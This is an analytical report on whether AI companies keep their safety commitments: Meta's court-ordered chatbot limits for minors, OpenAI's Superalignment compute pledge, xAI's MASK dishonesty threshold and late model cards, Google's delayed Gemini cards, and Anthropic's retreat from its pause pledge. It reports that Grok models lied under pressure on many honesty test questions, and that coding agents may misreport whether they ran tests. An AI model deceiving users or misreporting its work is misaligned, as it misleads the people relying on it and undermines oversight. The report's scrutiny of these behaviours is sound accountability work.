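A judge has since ordered Meta to control what its chatbots say to minors, but only in New Mexico. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued the company in 2023. During the trial, Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, testified that adults and adolescents can misuse Meta's chatbots for sexualised interactions, and described the dangers to users under 18.

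On 6 August 2026, Judge Bryan Biedscheid of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court ordered Meta to prevent users under 18 in the state from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots. Meta must also stop adults there from using a chatbot to simulate or discuss such an interaction with a minor. In the ruling, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), he observed that Meta had spent much of the case explaining how often adolescents get around its safety tools, yet "expressed exasperated surprise" that they did not use its chatbots as intended.

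This order overlaps with what Meta said in August 2025 it would do anyway, but a court can enforce the order. It doesn't require any of the three controls Meta promised. A character that helped with homework and never flirted would comply even if parents couldn't block it or see what their child discussed with it. The judge also limited his orders to Facebook and Instagram, so they don't cover WhatsApp, where users can also talk to Meta AI.

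The judgment could also make age checks stricter. If Meta believes a user is under 18 but can't estimate an exact age, it must treat them as a minor until they prove otherwise.

The duties last five years, and Meta must report on its compliance every June and December. The judge refused to appoint an independent monitor, so the state will have to rely largely on Meta's reports and return to court if it finds a violation. Brooke Istook of the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group, welcomed the supervision, but she may have been optimistic in saying that someone would now be "checking the homework of these companies" (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*).

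Meta has said it will appeal, and Torrez expects that to take "months, if not years", according to News From The States. If the company posts a bond, the five-year period pauses until the appeals end. Otherwise, Meta's first report is due on 31 December 2026.

A much larger settlement followed on 26 August, between Meta and 52 attorneys general from US states and territories, not including New Mexico. PPC Land (2026) reports that a federal judge in Oakland approved it the same day and started a six-month period for Meta to change its products, so the changes are due in late February 2027. The terms published by Meta (2026) include a two-hour daily limit for teenagers, which only a parent can lift, and a block on the apps between midnight and 6 a.m. Parents will also learn when a teenager links a second account. An independent auditor will test Meta's compliance every year for five years,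 which is more outside scrutiny than the New Mexico judge ordered.

Meta does not mention AI characters in its list of terms. The daily limit and the overnight block do not cover direct messages, and Meta does not explain in the list whether a private chat with a character would count as one. Fortune (2026) reports that Fairplay, a group that campaigns against marketing to children, responded to the settlement by calling on Congress to vote on the Kids Online Safety Act. Fairplay's criticism was about addictive design in general and did not mention the characters.

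If Meta restored Ohio teenagers' access to its AI characters without parental controls, the New Mexico judgment would not apply, and none of the settlement terms Meta has published would forbid it.

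## OpenAI's pledge of computing power for safety research

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI pledged a share of its computing power to safety research. Outsiders cannot check this pledge with a few test accounts, the way they could check Meta's suspension.

OpenAI made the pledge when it launched a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and then chief scientist of the company, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend. OpenAI was training ChatGPT partly on people's ratings of its answers, which works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones. The new team would look for ways to control systems too capable for people to judge, and aimed to solve the main technical problems within four years. OpenAI promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means computing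 power, most of which comes from specialised chips called GPUs.

### Why a fifth

Leike explained the size of the pledge in two podcast interviews that summer. In Filan (2023), *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, he said it had to be large enough to show that OpenAI was serious, but that a much larger pledge might have left too little computing power for training leading models. He thought it plausible that OpenAI was putting more into alignment than everyone else combined.

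The team needed so much computing power because it planned to "turn compute into alignment". For example, it wanted software that could explain what every part of a large model does. It hoped to later run many copies of an AI system that would do alignment research. Leike told Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that none of the existing methods was ready to run at scale. Using little computing power in the first year would therefore have been sensible, provided the team could get more when it had a use for it.

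Leike also defined "secured" as all the computing power OpenAI had access to or had ordered. He did not promise that the share would stay at 20% as the company bought more. He said the team might need much less than the pledged amount or might have to ask for more.

### Refused requests

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, the Fortune investigation (Kahn, 2024), reports that OpenAI gave each team a computing budget, revised it every quarter, and let researchers request extra "flex" capacity between revisions. Kahn's sources said that Superalignment's budget never came close to 20% and that managers routinely refused its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune.

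The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of computing power held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other board members to dismiss Sam Altman, whom OpenAI then rehired. Another said the team had lacked chips from the start. If the five are right, OpenAI may have meant to keep the pledge until the team lost its most influential supporter in an internal fight. The other account suggests that OpenAI never seriously tried to keep it.

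Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people ten months after announcing it. The company said it was redistributing the work, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

According to Tech Brew's summary, a 2026 New Yorker investigation reported that the team received only about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

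### How OpenAI restated the pledge

On 22 July 2024, Brian Schatz and four other senators wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI would honour the pledge (U.S. Senate, 2024). They also asked what steps it was taking to do so or, if it would not, what percentage it was spending on safety research. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says 'Dedicated' to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024), Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied nine days later that OpenAI would continue to uphold the pledge.

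The next day Altman posted his own version, which Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* (2024) reproduces. "As we said last July", he wrote, OpenAI was committed to giving "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company".

Altman's reference to "the entire company" had some basis. In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI called Superalignment its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute, and Leike told Wiblin that the compute was "not necessarily for this particular team". OpenAI could therefore give the team very little and still keep its pledge if other teams did enough of the same research.

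But "safety efforts" is much broader than the original purpose, which was aligning superintelligent AI. The announcement described the team's work as an addition to what OpenAI already did about misuse, bias and the safety of ChatGPT. Under Altman's wording, OpenAI could count that existing work towards the 20%. For example, it could include work on a filter that stops ChatGPT from explaining how to make a weapon, which wouldn't have counted in 2023.

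Altman also left out "secured to date". Taken literally, his version commits OpenAI to a fifth of all its computing power, far more than the company had offered.

OpenAI published a different 20% figure in August 2026. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this was the extra computing power needed for new systems that monitor its models. If monitoring adds 20 units to every 100 units of other work, it uses 20 of 120, or about 17% of the total. Monitoring would probably qualify as a safety effort under Altman's wording, but it is harder to count as the research OpenAI promised in 2023. OpenAI's own *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* treats monitoring and alignment research under separate headings. The figure shows that OpenAI can measure and publish this kind of computing use.

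### From 20 units to 356

Suppose the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year. A fifth of those chips would provide 20 units a year, or 80 over four years. But "20% of the compute" could also mean a total of 20 units over the four years, which OpenAI could use evenly, at 5 units a year, or mostly at the end.

One of Kahn's sources said the team itself didn't know which OpenAI meant. The source thought the promise could even allow 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and the rest in the fourth.

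Many people thought the pledge was larger than it was. The South China Morning Post dropped the words "to date" and reported that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of the compute "it has secured over the next four years". Wiblin introduced his interview by saying that OpenAI would give the project over 20% of its computing power, although Leike then explained the narrower meaning.

The difference becomes very large if OpenAI's computing power grows. The table shows a hypothetical case in which it rises by the same percentage each year, from 100 units in the first year to 1,000 in the fourth, for a total of about 1,780 units.

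| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of all computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the 2023 chips, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 4.5% |
| 20 units, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 1.1% |
| 20 units, mostly at the end | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 | 1.1% |
| A fifth of all chips as OpenAI grows | 20 | 43 | 93 | 200 | 356 | 20% |

Under either 20-unit reading, OpenAI could keep its promise while using almost 99% of its computing power for other things. In the fourth year, all 20 units would be 2% of that year's total, and an even share of 5 units would be 0.5%.

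Tenfold growth is an assumption, but OpenAI has expanded a great deal. Goldman (2025) reports that a single deal with the chipmaker AMD in October 2025 covered roughly six gigawatts of computing, about three times what the Hoover Dam can generate.

Promising a fixed amount was not dishonest. No company knows how many chips it will own in four years, so promising a fifth of them would have been reckless. But OpenAI benefited when people thought it had promised more, and Altman's post made the misunderstanding worse.

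In ten months, the team and anyone else working on the problem should have received about 17 units at 20 a year, or about 4 at 5 a year. The New Yorker's figure of 1% to 2% of the 2023 chips would have given the team between 0.8 and 1.7 units. That is far too little for either schedule unless other teams received the rest, but it is almost exactly what Kahn's source described as the slowest permissible start.

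### How far the evidence goes

Nearly all the evidence about the team's budget comes from anonymous sources. Kahn's sources feared losing their jobs or their OpenAI shares. The company's exit agreements then allowed it to take back vested shares from former employees who criticised it. Altman said OpenAI had never used that clause and was changing the paperwork.

Leike spoke under his own name, and his account fits theirs, though he gave no figure. OODA Loop also cites a member of the team, who said OpenAI often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised compute. That person may also have spoken to Fortune, so this may not be an additional witness.

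Researchers at an AI company usually want more chips than they get, and some of these people had just lost an argument about priorities. This could have affected whether they thought the refusals were reasonable, but it is less likely to explain why several people agreed that the team's share was far below 20%. The refusals also weaken the most natural defence of OpenAI, that the team used little computing power because its methods weren't ready. The team was asking for chips for experiments it wanted to run.

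The team's members may not have known how much computing power other groups at OpenAI used on the same problem. The evidence is therefore fairly strong that OpenAI kept Superalignment short of chips, but much weaker that the company as a whole is behind on its pledge. Fortune's headline that OpenAI "never delivered" was premature in May 2024, because the pledge runs until July 2027.

When the senators asked, OpenAI could have shown whether it was keeping its pledge by stating what percentage of its computing power it had used for safety research. It had a legitimate reason to keep the total secret from competitors, but a percentage would have revealed much less. Kwon's letter affirmed the pledge without saying how much computing power OpenAI had used. The company has published no figures since, so the promise counts as unverifiable.

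### A pledge that outsiders could check

The general rule that promises need measurable terms is easy to apply here. OpenAI would have had to state five things:

- The unit. Hours of chip time are simple to count, but an hour on an old chip does less work than an hour on a new one. If the old chips run at a third of the speed, 20% of the hours could provide much less than 20% of the work. Counting the calculations performed would avoid this.
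- The baseline. OpenAI would give the amount it had secured on 5 July 2023 and say how it treats orders that arrive late or never. It could show the total to an auditor in confidence and publish only percentages.
- The schedule. A minimum for each year would have exposed a shortfall by July 2024. It could still have started low, to give the researchers time to develop their methods.
- What counts as safety work. Training a model on human ratings makes it better behaved and also easier to sell, as Leike pointed out to Filan, so a company could book the same work as safety or as product development. OpenAI would need a rule for such cases. It may need one more now, since it has been merging safety work into its research organisation, a change that The Next Web connects with the departure of its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, in 2026.
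- Who reports. The company would publish a figure each year, and someone independent would check it against the records of what ran on its chips.

OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire were starting to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. These organizations might also be able to check how much computing power goes to safety research. OpenAI's summary of their task doesn't include computing budgets, but OpenAI could add them before the four years covered by its pledge end.

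A strict quota might also do some harm, because researchers who had to use 20 units by a certain date could waste many of them on poor experiments. Leike said in 2023 that he wanted to use the compute wisely. OpenAI could instead promise to grant the alignment researchers' requests up to a stated limit, and publish how much they asked for and how much they got. This would let the researchers start slowly without letting managers turn them down whenever another team wanted the chips.

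## Late safety documents at xAI and Google

A promise to publish a document is easy to check, unlike OpenAI's pledge of computing power. Google signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, and so did xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which develops the Grok models. Both have since opened models to the public days or weeks before publishing safety information about them. xAI also set itself a numerical limit for releasing models, and within a week reported a result well above it.

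### xAI's two deadlines

xAI's Seoul deadline for a safety framework was the summit in France, which opened on 10 February 2025. xAI (2025) produced a draft with that date. The company expected the draft to apply only to "future models not currently in development", and planned to release an updated version "within three months". xAI (2025) repeated both statements in a version dated 20 February.

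The draft therefore placed no limits on any model xAI was then offering or building. *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* describes an eight-page document covering xAI's priorities and testing plans. It also reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that xAI had not explained how it would identify and carry out measures to reduce risks, an explanation the Seoul commitments required. At best, xAI kept only part of its Seoul promise.

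The three months xAI set in its draft ended on 10 May, or on 20 May counting from the second version. xAI published the finished framework on 20 August, about three months late on either count. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article presenting the Midas Project's findings, counts from the Seoul deadline instead and calls the framework six months late, which is also correct.

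xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, while the framework was overdue, and did not publish a model card with it. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, contrasted this with Musk's long record of warning about the dangers of AI. The card appeared on the same day as the framework, about six weeks after the launch.

### A limit on dishonest answers

METR notes that the frameworks of xAI and the start-up Magic rely on numerical test results much more than other companies' frameworks do. In the August framework, xAI (2025) set two numerical conditions for releasing a system. The system had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to have "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK".

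MASK is a set of 1,000 questions that measures whether a model says what it believes when it is under pressure to lie. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes the procedure:

1. The testers give the model a scenario in which lying would be to its advantage, and record its answer.
2. They find out what the model believes by asking about the same matter in a separate scenario.
3. They count a lie if the model's beliefs are consistent and its first answer explicitly contradicts them.

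The dishonesty rate is the number of lies divided by the number of questions:

dishonesty rate = lies / all questions

This formula is lenient towards a model with unstable beliefs. Suppose a model has a consistent belief on 800 of the 1,000 questions and contradicts it on 450 of those. Its dishonesty rate is 45%, which is under the limit, although it lied on 56% of the questions where it had a consistent belief.

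Critics also doubted that this was the right thing to measure. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of a catastrophically misaligned AI. This is largely fair, because a harmless model may lie when a scenario pushes it to, and a dangerous one might answer every MASK question honestly. But xAI chose the test itself and set a limit that allows lies on almost half the questions, so it should at least be able to stay under that limit.

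### Grok Code Fast 1

xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated six days after the framework, reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI released the model anyway. It explained that the model was intended for coding and that it did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant, so the results "do not currently pose serious concerns".

Gallagher interprets this as a claim that the limit did not apply to a coding model. xAI did not quite make that claim, because it never mentioned the limit in the card. It had not exempted coding models in the framework either, where the condition covers "system deployment" in general. Elsewhere in the card, xAI said it ran its usual safety tests because customers could use the model for ordinary chat through its API. It also ran MASK in that setting, without the software that turns the model into a coding agent.

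Honesty also matters in a coding model. Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control of an AI system is, if anything, greater when it acts on its own. Programmers who delegate work to an agent also need to know whether it really ran the tests it says it ran. xAI, renamed SpaceXAI after SpaceX bought it, later built a test of this kind of honesty. Its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 scored 84% for describing its own work honestly, compared with 65% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A good result on such a test would have been a much better argument for releasing Grok Code Fast 1 than a forecast of how customers would use it.

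xAI had a possible defence in the last paragraph of its framework. There it said that for some types of release, the benefits might outweigh the risks that a particular benchmark identified. Its example was a model with hacking skills that it might give to trusted defenders. xAI could have argued that a coding model was also a special type of release, but it did not mention this clause in the card or set out any benefits to weigh against the 71.9%. The clause also makes the limit nearly meaningless if xAI can invoke it without saying so. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades AI companies, concluded that no procedure connected a breach of xAI's thresholds to its decisions about releases.

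### The later models

Grok Code Fast 1 was not the only breach. The model cards and press reports give these figures:

| Model | Date of model card | Dishonesty rate | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 20 August 2025 | 43% | MASK |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 26 August 2025 | 71.9% | MASK |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 19 September 2025 | 47% | MASK |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 19 September 2025 | 63% | MASK |
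| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 17 November 2025 | 49% | MASK |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 17 November 2025 | 46% | MASK |
| Grok 4.20 | 7 April 2026 | 27% | Modified MASK |
| Grok 4.5 | 14 July 2026 | 0.67% | MASK-Rectified |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 1.90% | MASK-Rectified |

Grok 4 Fast is harder for xAI to defend because it was a general-purpose model. Customers could switch off its reasoning to get faster answers, and in that mode it exceeded the limit by 13 percentage points. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that adding a sentence telling the model to be truthful reduced the rates to 21% with reasoning and 54% without, which was still over the limit.

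xAI had also written in its framework that it used the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to tell its models not to deceive users. In the Grok 4 Fast card, it first says that it applied this measure and later that the deployed system prompt contained no explicit instruction of the kind. It recommended that developers who cared about truthfulness add one themselves. So for this model xAI missed its limit and, by its own later statement in the card, left out a safeguard it had described a month earlier.

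Grok 4.1 met the limit, but only just. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* reports the 49% and 46% rates, both worse than Grok 4's. (Gallagher calls the 49% an "honesty rate", but it is the share of dishonest answers.) If one treats the 1,000 questions as a random sample, the margin of error is about three points:

2 × √(0.49 × 0.51 / 1000) ≈ 0.032

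The true rate could then be between about 46% and 52%, so the test can't show that Grok 4.1 was below the limit, though it does show that Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4 Fast without reasoning were above it.

Some of the apparently large improvement from 43% for Grok 4 to 27% for Grok 4.20 may be real, but the two scores may not be comparable. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) says the company used "a modified version" of MASK but doesn't explain the changes. Its 43% for Grok 4 is the same figure xAI published in August 2025, before it mentioned any modification. Unless Grok 4 happened to score the same on both versions, the comparison mixes results from different tests.

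### How the limit disappeared

At the end of December 2025, xAI (2025) repeated the MASK limit in a new framework written to comply with a California law on frontier AI. Its replacement, in force since 30 June 2026, contains no MASK limit or any other numerical threshold (xAI, 2026). It says that xAI will release a model only if xAI determines that the risks are acceptable. Two weeks later, in the Grok 4.5 card, xAI described the model's MASK result as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

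The promise to stay below 50% therefore counts as withdrawn. In the new framework, xAI gave no specific reason for dropping the limit, saying only that it may change its approach as it gains experience. That hardly satisfies the Seoul commitments, which require companies to explain publicly why they change their approach.

The company also changed how it graded the test. Under MASK-Rectified, an answer no longer counts as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. This is sensible in principle, since an actor who speaks a false line isn't lying. But xAI has not published results for one model under both methods, so readers can't tell how much of the fall from 27% to 0.67% came from better behaviour rather than the new grading.

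If the new grading is fair, xAI gave up its commitment to the 50% limit just when it had become easy to keep. Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 would have easily passed even a 5% limit.

xAI does deserve some credit for publishing the 71.9%. Critics needed only two of the company's own documents to find the breach, and they would have found nothing if it had set a vaguer limit or kept the result to itself. Under the June 2026 framework, an outsider who disagrees with a release has no number to point to. Several other companies have never offered one, and they have avoided this kind of embarrassment as a result.

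### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's disputes have been about timing. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 under the label "experimental", and published a model card on 16 April, 22 days later. Google said it had held back the card because the release was experimental. In an open letter in August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting them.

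Whether Google broke a promise depends partly on which promise is meant. The Seoul commitments set a date for publishing a safety framework, and Google had a framework. They also call for openness about how companies apply their frameworks, but set no deadline for reporting on each model. In 2023, Google had promised the White House that it would publish a report on every significant new model, again without a deadline. On a literal reading, a model card that arrives after three weeks keeps the promise. But these reports are meant to tell people what a model can do and how the company tested it, and the public used Gemini 2.5 Pro for 22 days without that information.

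Google's reason has some merit. A company may change an experimental model before final release, and a card for the early version would soon be out of date. But the card Google published in April was for a model that was still not generally available, so Google evidently could describe an unfinished product.

### The Deep Think update

The second dispute concerned Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini spends more time reasoning about hard problems. Google released an updated version on 12 February 2026. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher reports that the Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. After a further question, Google added that it had done additional safety evaluations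 and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher concludes that Deep Think had probably been running on this new model, which would mean that Google answered questions about one model with evaluations of another. The timing makes this plausible, but Google could also have improved the old model's reasoning mode while it finished the new model separately.

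Google's Frontier Safety Framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The two sides can read this differently:

- Critics can say that the wording is about performance, whatever the company calls the product. A score that rises from 31.1% to 84.6% is a material increase by any normal standard, so Google owed new evaluations even if the underlying model was unchanged.
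- Google can say that the underlying model determines the risk, and that a mode which gives the same model more time doesn't create a new one. The comparison is also uneven, because the 31.1% was for Gemini 3 Pro itself and not for an earlier version of Deep Think. Some of the gap may come from the extra reasoning time.

The critics have the better reading. More reasoning time may allow a model to complete a hard, dangerous task, and the improvement is just as useful to a malicious user whether it comes from a new model or a new mode. Under Google's rule, a large gain in performance is enough to require a check, even though success at abstract puzzles doesn't show that a model is dangerous.

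Google may still have kept this promise. The wording Gallagher quotes requires the company to evaluate the update, which Google says it did, but not to publish the results before launch. So outsiders can't verify that Google kept the promise, and the complaint about the missing report is based on the broader expectation that a company will show its evidence when it releases a much stronger system.

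### Why a late card is worth less

A company that receives a serious objection before a release can briefly delay the release to fix the problem. After the release, it may have to withdraw a product that customers have already built into their own software. Outsiders can criticise a late card, but they can no longer influence the decision to release the model.

In the Grok 4 card, xAI named the model's expert-level knowledge of biology as the area of highest concern. On a test of solving problems in virology experiments, Grok 4 answered 60% of the questions correctly through the API and 71% on the website, compared with 22.1% for human experts. xAI said it had installed filters to block help with biological and chemical weapons. But it described the safeguards as of 20 August and didn't say whether the filters were working when the model launched in July. For about six weeks, outside biologists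 had no published results to examine, and even afterwards they couldn't tell how well xAI had protected the model at launch.

### What a label can decide

Companies usually tie their promises to an event, such as the "release" or "deployment" of a "new model", and they also choose what to call each product. If a preview doesn't count as a release, millions of people can use it without Google having to publish a model card. An upgrade labeled a mode rather than a new model may not need its own card.

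| Product | Label at first access | Time until a model card |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Experimental | 22 days |
| Deep Think update | Mode of an existing model | 7 days, if the Gemini 3.1 Pro card covers it |
| Grok 4 | None | About 6 weeks |
| Grok 4.20 | Beta | 7 weeks |
| Grok 4.5 | None | 6 days |
| Grok 4.6 | None | Same day |

The figure for Grok 4.20 counts the delay from 17 February 2026, when the beta appeared, according to the news article *Grok 4.20 pushes xAI's truth-first bet*. xAI has not publicly argued that the beta label excused the delay. It was nearly as late with the card for Grok 4, which had no beta label, so the label doesn't explain every late card.

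But they could let a company avoid publishing altogether. Suppose it must publish a card only when a model becomes generally available. It releases a preview in January and replaces it with better previews in April and July. Customers have used three models, but the company has not had to publish a card because none of them became generally available.

Previews are useful, and requiring a full report before a company shows a prototype to a few dozen testers would be excessive. A better rule would require a report from the first day any member of the public can use the model, free or paid, but let the company publish a short provisional card and complete it later. xAI has shown that this can work. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) came out with the model on 12 August 2026, and five days later the company published a revision with a list of changes, including corrected results on four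 tests, one of which was MASK. The list does not give the old figures, so readers need a saved copy of the first version to see how large the errors were.

### Releases since July 2026

xAI's punctuality has improved, though from a low base. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch of Grok 4.5 on 8 July. Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, pointed out that it came without a model card, and the company published one dated 14 July. Grok 4.6 had its card on the first day. In SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), dated 21 September, the company promised its "best-calibrated safeguards to date", a description that means little without detailed results.

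These cards contain more tests than the ones from 2025, but none of the results is tied to a published limit that would stop a release. The Future of Life Institute gave xAI an F in July and moved it from fourth place to seventh out of nine companies. The institute considered evidence only up to 3 June, so the grade doesn't reflect the new framework or the later releases.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, received a C, the third-best grade. The institute credited it with extending its framework to manipulation, misalignment and models used inside the company, but found it unclear who could stop a release independently of the executives. It also asked for measurable thresholds. Clarifying that authority and adding thresholds would not settle the disputes over Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think, which were about when Google must publish safety documents and which products need them.

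Musk said on 10 November that xAI's next model, Grok 4.8, was still in training and would begin with a limited rollout, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026). xAI's June framework requires it to evaluate a model before "wider deployment" but does not define that term. If xAI doesn't count the limited rollout as wider deployment, customers could be using Grok 4.8 before the evaluations are finished.

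## Anthropic's pledge to pause

xAI dropped its limit on dishonest answers without giving a specific reason. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a much bigger promise, to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind, and explained at length why.

### The policy of 2023

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Anthropic placed its model at the time, Claude 2, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. It would also reach level 3 if it passed half of the tasks in a test for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help.

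Each level had its own safeguards. Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic had to protect the weights well enough that criminals and other non-state attackers were unlikely to steal them. Before releasing one, it had to have leading experts try and fail to get dangerous help from the model. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

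Anthropic planned to test a model whenever its effective compute, which counts improvements in training methods as well as extra chips, had grown fourfold. It aimed to set the tests to trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected real danger. For example, if the danger begins at 600 units, the tests trigger at 100. A model tested at 99 units would fall just below the trigger and be tested again at 396, about a third below the danger point.

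If a test triggered and the safeguards were missing, Anthropic would follow these steps:

1. Pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious.
2. If it had, write better tests and amend the policy before continuing.
3. If the model really was close to the next level, stay paused until the safeguards for that level were in place.
4. If the model had already passed it, lock down the weights and decide whether to delete them.

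Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It wrote in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models did "not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose a catastrophic risk. It allowed itself to loosen the rules substantially only in an "extreme emergency", such as if a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments.

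Anthropic used the pledge to promote the policy. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement to the British government, it described the commitment to pause as perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect" and said it was adopting the policy unilaterally.

### Smaller changes before the large one

Anthropic loosened parts of the policy well before 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces how the emergency exception grew. In the second version, from October 2024, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protection. This meant a careless competitor could trigger the exception, whereas the first version had required something like a rogue state.

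The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, records two more changes. In March 2025 the company dropped its commitment to define tests for each safety level before reaching the one below it. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed the level 3 security standard so that safeguards no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the weights. The company began applying the level 3 safeguards that month.

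Anthropic defended the May change with the reasonable argument that few employees could steal a model and that a jailbreak (a way of tricking the model into ignoring its restrictions) was a likelier route to misuse. But the timing looks bad, because the company relaxed a requirement just when it had to meet it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which included this change, still described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

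### Version 3.0, clause by clause

| Subject | September 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards fall behind | Anthropic pauses training or delays release | Anthropic promises a delay only in two situations, both of which depend on competitors |
| Competitors' dangerous models | No excuse for Anthropic's own | May help justify going ahead, if Anthropic explains this publicly |
| Safeguards for future models | Anthropic must have them before it continues | Mostly recommendations for the whole industry |
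| Money | Anthropic plans its finances to support a pause | No such clause |
| Reporting | Test results after release, where possible | A risk report every three to six months, also covering some internal models |
| Amendments | The board approves them, and Anthropic updates the text before acting on them | The board approves them, and Anthropic publishes them by the day they take effect |

Anthropic still commits to the level 3 protections against chemical and biological weapons regardless of what others do. It moved stronger protections, including security against most state-backed hackers, to a list of recommendations that it "cannot commit to following" alone.

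An appendix lists the two situations in which Anthropic still promises to delay. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks, and Anthropic will wait until its own safeguards are as good. "Highly capable" roughly means able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

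These conditions don't cover the most likely case, a close race in which at least one company is careless. Anthropic would then have no duty to delay, however dangerous it believed its model to be. It would have to admit the danger in a risk report. If it relied heavily on competitors' behaviour in deciding to go ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's mission, would have to approve the report.

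The change is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. Anthropic did, however, explain the change publicly, as the Seoul text requires.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on what every developer does. If it stopped while others continued, it says, the companies with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME in remarks reprinted by Futurism that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

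A simple calculation shows what this argument needs. Suppose four companies are building powerful models, and each independently has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is

all four continue: 1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 7.8%

one stops: 1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9%

So a pause by one company helps unless it raises the risk from each of the other three by about a third, from 2% to about 2.7%. That could happen if Anthropic's research and example make its competitors much safer, and there is some evidence that they do. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one. But Anthropic's policy still contained the pledge then. Williams and Freund worry that competitors will now copy Anthropic's retreat from the pledge without copying its new reports.

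The company also argued that no single developer could put the strongest safeguards in place. It cited a RAND report that called protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". It said that defining the higher safety levels loosely enough to comply easily would have undermined the purpose of the policy.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, wanted to change the earlier rules partly because of the pressure they created inside the company. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could force Anthropic to stop for years, so he felt enormous pressure to find that models had not crossed them, or that the safeguards were good enough. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions so far, but he wanted staff to be able to write honest risk assessments without shutting down the company's main business.

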